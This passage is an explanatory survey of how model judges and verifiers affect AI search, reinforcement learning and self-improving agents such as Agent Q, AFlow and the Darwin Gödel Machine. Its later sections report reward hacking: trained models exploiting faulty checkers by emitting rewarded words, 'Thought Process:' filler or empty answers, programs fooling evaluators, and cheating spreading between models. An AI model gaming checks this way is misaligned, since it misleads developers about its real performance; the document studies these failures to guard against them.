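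The search procedure also affects how much an inaccurate judge hurts results. ReSCALE avoided a decline at large budgets without changing the value network. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) presents a tree search that, after each finished attempt, deletes beginnings it has already explored heavily, so later attempts must try different plans. When a model checking its own work replaced a specialized process reward model, all the methods scored substantially lower, but the tree search still had the best average and came first on three of the four tasks. A weaker judge therefore doesn't always make tree search the worse choice, although it did in the 2024 simulation.

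### Stronger generators and more judges

A judge's error rates can also change when the generator improves. Iyengar reanalysed public data from 26 models and found that fixed tests accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The pattern was nearly as strong on MBPP.

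Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but Stroebl and colleagues reported that weaker models had more false positives. The two results are compatible because the papers define false positives differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

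Reward models showed the same pattern when the threshold was fixed, with 16 of 19 accepting more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter generator than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger generator, which is no more than chance. The reward models had scored everything from the stronger generator higher. A developer can correct for this by measuring the judge again and resetting its threshold for each new generator, but a test that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust.

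Adding judges doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar simulated repeated judging by drawing each verdict from one of eight language-model judges and taking the majority. Extra verdicts lower the accuracy ceiling when they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote was nearly certain to accept them.

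In practice, the extra verdicts did little harm, changing the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, but they mostly wasted money. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 samples. Fewer of the wrong answers there got past most of the judges, so the vote corrected mistakes instead of confirming them.

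How strict the judge should be also depends on the budget. When a software agent made one attempt at each bug, rejecting patches that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other attempt to submit. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better. Iyengar recommends measuring both of the judge's error rates on a small labelled sample before dividing a budget between generating and judging. Plans made this way came within 0.8 points of the best available plan, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

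### Deciding which mistake to avoid

If nobody checks the accepted answer, the main danger is that the judge accepts a wrong one, because that ends the search. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and used a very strict acceptance rule for this reason. Three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 384 proofs for each problem. Two of them each judged every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models used the judges' criticisms to revise up to 16 of the best proofs, for at most eight rounds.

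Requiring unanimous verdicts rejects some correct proofs in order to keep out wrong ones. If each verdict passed a correct proof 98% of the time, 16 independent verdicts would all pass it 72% of the time. A wrong proof that each verdict passed half the time would pass all 16 about once in 65,000 tries. Verdicts from two versions of one model are far from independent, so the real protection against wrong proofs is weaker, but the tradeoff is still right for a system that can keep sampling proofs.

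The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. Four proofs earned full marks, and the other two earned one point each. During the contest, the judges' scores implied a total of about 32, and the excess came entirely from the two failed problems. A separate panel of models also overrated the same proofs, so Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a blind spot that model judges share. This run is good evidence that judged search can work on hard problems without a proof checker, but it didn't compare the method with reranking on the same budget, and the system revised whole proofs instead of searching over partial ones.

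If experts will check whatever the judge accepts, the priority is reversed. Rejecting a rare correct solution may lose a discovery, while accepting a wrong one only costs an expert some time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on how many correct solutions the judge may reject, such as 5%, and try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit. The number of solutions that experts must read for each correct one is

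1 + (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

The number of solutions experts read for each correct one is 1 divided by the acceptance ceiling, which is the share of judge-accepted solutions that are correct. If 1% of all solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 62% of the wrong ones, experts read about 66 solutions for each correct one. They read about 32 if the judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and about 11 if it accepts 10%.

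Those acceptance rates are close to the paper's results on a set of competition proofs with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Simple voting accepted 62% of the wrong proofs, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping. The new method, OSVerify, accepted 30%. It splits a proof into progressively smaller parts, has a model propose possible errors in each part, and checks separately whether each error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging one specific error is easier than judging a whole proof. Training the model that checks the errors reduced acceptance to 10%.

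Even without that training, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b reduced the number of wrong solutions needing review by an average of 46% across three sets of proofs. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues used the same solutions to choose thresholds that met the limit and to measure the results. On new problems, the judge might reject more correct proofs than intended. But the method has also helped an AI system prove three open conjectures related to the Langlands program.

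### Have current judges met the old threshold?

Three of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, all from early 2026, exceeded 90% on JudgeBench, but passing the old threshold doesn't show that tree search is now worthwhile. GPT-3.5 had already reached 90% on Spider once it could see the query results. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8% on the school mathematics programs, but even a perfect judge gave tree search no significant advantage there.

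JudgeBench also doesn't test most of what a search requires of a judge. Its pairs contain only finished answers, so they don't test how well a judge evaluates partial ones. Each pair has one right answer and one wrong one, whereas a search on a hard problem may give the judge a hundred wrong answers for each right one. A pairwise score doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge would accept if it saw them one at a time, or whether it would give its highest scores to correct answers. Current judges are probably much better in search than those of 2024, but JudgeBench can't show by how much, or whether the improvement justifies the extra cost.

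A direct test would resemble the experiment in which Koh and colleagues replaced their web agent's judge with ground truth. It would use a current generator and a current judge on tasks with hidden answers, and compare tree search, reranking and majority voting with the same total compute, including the judge's calls. It would need to include compute budgets as large as those people intend to use, since we can't predict results at large budgets from results at small ones. The researchers should also record how often the judge accepted right and wrong states that the search reached, with separate figures for the states it scored highest. If tree search beat reranking with the same judge and the same budget, the judge would be accurate enough for that task, whatever its score on JudgeBench.

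## Using judged search to improve the agent itself

The search methods described so far improve one answer without changing the model, so a mistake by the judge affects only that answer. Developers can make the gains last by training a model on what a search found, using a judge's scores as training rewards, or searching for a better design for the agent. With these methods, the judge's mistakes can also affect later tasks.

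### Training on good and bad branches

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, trained a web agent on its own searches. The agent runs Monte Carlo tree search over web pages. On each page the model proposes several actions, and a critic (the same model with a different prompt) ranks them by repeatedly picking the best one left. When an attempt ends, its success or failure goes back up the tree. Each action's value is then

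Q = α × (share of attempts through this action that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (value from the critic's ranking)

Suppose α is 0.5. Three of the four attempts that began by choosing a date succeeded, and the critic's ranking scores that action 0.9, so its value is 0.825. Only one of the four attempts that began by scrolling down succeeded, and the critic's ranking scores that action 0.3, so its value is 0.275. Two actions on the same page become a training pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

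The model learns from these pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−ln σ(β × [ln(p_w / q_w) − ln(p_l / q_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the better and worse action, q_w and q_l are their probabilities before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one. The formula doesn't include the difference in value between the two actions, so a pair that the critic put in the wrong order counts as much as a correct one.

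The main test was booking tables on the live website OpenTable.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.6% |
| Trained to imitate 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Then DPO on search branches, without the critic | 75.2% |
| Then DPO on search branches, with the critic (Agent Q) | 81.7% |
| Agent Q, also searching during the test | 95.4% |

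About three quarters of the paper's headline rise from 18.6% to 81.7% came from imitating successful attempts. The critic added 6.5 points. On WebShop, the simulated shop, training on search branches scored only 0.9 points higher than ordinary DPO. Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to task length, since a booking took about 14 steps and a WebShop purchase about 7. In a longer attempt, the final result gives less information about which steps were good.

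A judge also decided whether a booking was successful. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, used the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions to check the date, party size, contact details and final click. Its verdicts determined the training rewards and apparently the reported success rates as well. If it missed some kind of mistake, training would have encouraged that mistake and the reported success rate would still have risen.

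*ExACT* (2024) compares two ways of training a model on a tree search. One uses only the best actions the search found, while the other uses the whole path through the tree, including dead ends and backtracking. The second could teach the model to explore and backtrack without an outside search procedure.

### A value model that learns from looking ahead

Agent Q trains the generator. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained the judge instead, without any rewards or human labels. Their method, self-taught lookahead, works as follows:

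1. Run a search on practice tasks, using the current judge for the values.
2. At each state, try the proposed actions and have the judge score the states they lead to.
3. Take the highest of these scores, multiplied by a discount factor, as the better estimate of the original state's value.
4. Write a training example that contains the best action, the state it led to, the judge's reasons for scoring that state and the new value.
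5. Fine-tune the judge on these examples.

The judge then learns to predict what will happen next before it gives a score. This can work without rewards because later states are often easier to judge. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a search results page will lead to the right shoes, but a product page shows the size and price.

For WebShop, 50 practice tasks gave about 1,500 examples for training Llama 3.1 8B. During the test, the agent took the highest-value action at each step. The table shows success rates on 500 new tasks.

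| Judge | GPT-3.5 as generator | GPT-4o as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after self-taught lookahead | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

The small judge matched GPT-4o with one generator and came close with the other. Changing the generator made little difference, unlike in the Game of 24 experiments with Tree of Thoughts, where the generator mattered more than the judge. Mendes and Ritter also found that the method was 37 times cheaper than LATS and visited half as many pages. It did not need to press the "buy" button to learn whether an attempt had succeeded.

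The written reasons seem to matter more than the new values. In a separate comparison, the untrained judge reached 30% success, training it on the values alone raised this to 34%, and including the reasons raised it to 42%. These percentages look like results on 50 tasks, so the gain from 30% to 34% may be only two tasks.

As in Agent Alpha, taking the highest score favours states that the judge overrates. If three next pages are each worth 0.5 and the judge gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the current page gets a training value of 0.7 before any discount. Repeated rounds could compound this error, since each round learns from the previous round's scores. On WebShop a second round didn't help, though Mendes and Ritter attribute this to the difficulty of predicting more than one page ahead. In the Game of 24, where they ran four rounds, performance on new puzzles fell at first and then recovered.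 Finished puzzles can be checked to see whether they equal 24, which probably helped to correct the values.

### A judge's score as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, used a judge for part of that score. Their model, based on Qwen3-8B, reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case, looks up statutes and sentencing guidelines, lists the factors that affect the sentence, and predicts a prison term. The larger Qwen3-32B judges the list with a rubric that asks whether the facts support each factor. The reward is

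R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

where O is 1 if the predicted term falls in the correct one of ten ranges and 0 otherwise, and P is the judge's score between 0 and 1. A wrong sentence can earn at most 0.2 and a right one always earns at least 0.8, so the judge can't make a wrong sentence look better than a right one.

The judge has more influence than its weight of 0.2 suggests. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others written for the same case, usually by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If every answer in a group predicts the wrong range, O is 0 for all of them and their rewards differ only because of the judge's scores. In a group of two such answers, judge scores of 0.5 and 0.7 give rewards of 0.10 and 0.14, which become −1 and +1 after this adjustment, the same values a wrong and a right answer would get. The model was right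 less than half the time, so groups with no right answer were probably common.

The finished system predicted the correct range in 44.3% of 1,698 cases from a dataset it hadn't trained on, compared with 37.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. To test the judge's contribution, Chen, Li and colleagues removed its part of the reward. After 140 training steps, accuracy was 38.4% with the judge and 36.2% without it, a difference of about 37 cases. Accuracy was higher with the judge at every checkpoint, by 1.1 to 3.9 points, but the comparison ended well before the system reached 44.3%, so the judge's effect on the finished system is unknown.

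The researchers also checked the judge against three legal experts, who rated the factor lists for 200 cases from 1 to 10. Each list's combined rating was the majority rating or, if there was no majority, the median. The combined ratings correlated at 0.587 with Qwen3-32B's scores, 0.451 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.324 with GPT-4o's. The correlation among the experts was 0.637, so Qwen3-32B looks almost as good as an expert.

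But a rating usually correlates better with the average of several experts' ratings than with one expert's. If 0.637 is the average correlation between two experts, a fourth expert's expected correlation with the average of the other three is 0.637 / √((1 + 2 × 0.637) / 3), or about 0.73. So the judge is further from expert level than the paper's comparison suggests. It was still useful, and was clearly a better choice than GPT-4o for these cases.

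A check on 200 lists also can't show how accurate the judge remains once a model trains against it. For example, if the rubric only covers whether the facts support each listed factor, the model could earn a high score by listing the obvious factors and leaving out the disputed ones.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to repeat

Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used for this kind of training, including answer checkers, program tests and model judges. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but training may stall or collapse if the model can find an error in the verifier and trigger it at will.

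The tolerance for random errors follows from the way GRPO compares answers. A correct answer's average reward is the verifier's true positive rate (TPR), and a wrong answer's is its false positive rate (FPR). The difference is

J = TPR − FPR

Subtracting the group's average reward leaves a signal proportional to J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At a J of 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. One reviewed study reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Some models are less robust,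 and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. With a fixed training budget, random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

Errors that the model could exploit did far more damage. On arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the checker rewarded the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Another group trained a model against a judge that tended to accept any answer that opened like careful reasoning. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

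Reranking selects answers that the judge overrates, but only if the generator writes them. Training makes the generator write them more often. A judging mistake that affects one answer in a thousand at the start may affect most answers by the end, so a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to what it will reward later.

Rubrics don't remove the problem. A medical study tracked the rubric items for which a model newly received credit during training. Under a weak judge, the undeserved share of this credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong judge, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria had left out something that mattered.

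Developers can retrain a judge on the tricks a model has found to fool it. In one study this prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found further tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested such defences during training. They also warn that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. The distinction between random and exploitable errors is convincing because a clear mechanism and controlled experiments support it, but the exact tolerances may not carry over to other models.

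### Searching for a better workflow

An agent's behaviour also depends on the program around the model, which determines what to ask, how many answers to sample and whether to check them. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for better programs of this kind, called workflows, using a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. In each round, the search selects an earlier workflow, usually a high-scoring one, and a model makes one change to it, such as adding a vote or rewriting a prompt. The search runs the new workflow five times on practice problems and records its score and whether the change helped. The model uses this record when making later changes to the same workflow.

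AFlow scored candidate workflows using known answers and executed tests rather than a judge. With GPT-4o-mini doing the tasks, the workflows it found averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for majority voting, the best hand-designed method. At one point the search added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning, then abandoned it because accuracy fell. A search can therefore use tests to determine whether a workflow should include a judge.

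For writing tasks, which have no tests, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues replaced the test score with a score out of 20 from GPT-4o, added up across four criteria. They ran eight rounds on a request for a novel and eight on proposing research ideas, and had three people score the same outputs.

| Round | Novel, judge | Novel, people | Ideas, judge | Ideas, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
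| 2 | 16 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 13 | 17.6 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 12.3 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 17 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| 8 | 20 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

The judge's scores were too high, but it agreed with the people about the best and worst round in both tasks, and a search needs only the right order. However, its scores for ideas were so close together that a little noise could have changed their order. It also gave full marks to a 27,000-word novel when the request was apparently for exactly 20,000 words. One novel and one set of ideas are too few to show that the judge would keep choosing well in a longer search.

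Newer systems still rely on execution when it is available. *HierFlow* (2026) splits a task into parts, runs a small tree search over programs for each part, and keeps the highest-scoring program that runs.

### Agents and programs that rewrite code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program while the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. The system keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks one as a parent, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent then attempts 10 real programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The best agents attempt 200 in total.

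After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%, though current agents do much better. The changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. Keeping weaker agents was useful too, because the best agent descended from two that had scored below their own parents.

Executed tests selected the agents, but the parent relied on a model's judgement to diagnose its own failures. A wrong diagnosis usually wastes a round, because the new agent does no better on the tests. Some of the evolved agents also contained a judge, since one discovered feature was to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose among them.

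Selecting agents by their test scores can still overstate progress. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the search used 50 tasks, and its best agent solved 38.0% of them but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so nearly a third of the apparent gain came from choosing the agent that did best on those 50 tasks.

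More recent work changes what the search can edit and how it chooses parents. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite the procedure that produces their modifications, and they aren't limited to coding. Outside coding, such systems would more often need a judge. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Choosing a parent is like judging unfinished work, because an agent's current score may be a poor predictor of how well its descendants can do.

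AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user supplies, not its own code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains that Gemini models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators run and score the results, and the best correct programs become the starting points for more changes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that for 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's programs matched the best known method in 38 and improved on it in 14. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google uses its results in data centres, chip designs and the training of AI models.

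Programs can also get high scores by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes candidates that did this by returning an unexpected type of data. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent acts as a judge, reading each candidate program and rejecting those that exploit the scoring function. This is a fairly safe use of a judge, because its approval can't raise a program's score. If it misses an exploit, the search is no worse off than it would be without a judge, and if it rejects a legitimate program, the search loses one candidate.

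A judge can also suggest what to try next. In *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026), a model reads the current program and its test results, lists the geographic knowledge that seems to be missing and writes queries to look it up. As with Reflexion's notes, a poor suggestion wastes an attempt, but the system still uses test results to choose which programs to keep.

For important results, a separate final check is better than trusting the search's own score. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the best known bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Afterwards the researchers converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated the bound, rounding only in the direction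 that couldn't make it look better than it was.

### Where a judging error ends up

In reranking, a judging error spoils one answer. Training combines thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent bias ends up in the model's weights, where nobody can find and delete it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one at every second training step. This prevented the collapse, but the model kept producing the word or phrase that the faulty checker rewarded.

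Such errors can also spread from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which six models learned from examples written by another model, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Within 100 steps of further training, two of the six had begun to cheat, and their real performance collapsed.

An error in choosing a design affects every task that the design later handles. If the judge in AFlow overrated long answers, the winning workflow would give every user long answers. Later designs would inherit this tendency, and testing them with the same judge would reinforce it. But a design is code, which people can read. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which change came from which parent, so a developer who discovers a harmful change can remove it or return to an earlier agent. A developer can also return to an earlier version of a trained model, but loses everything else the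 model has learned since.
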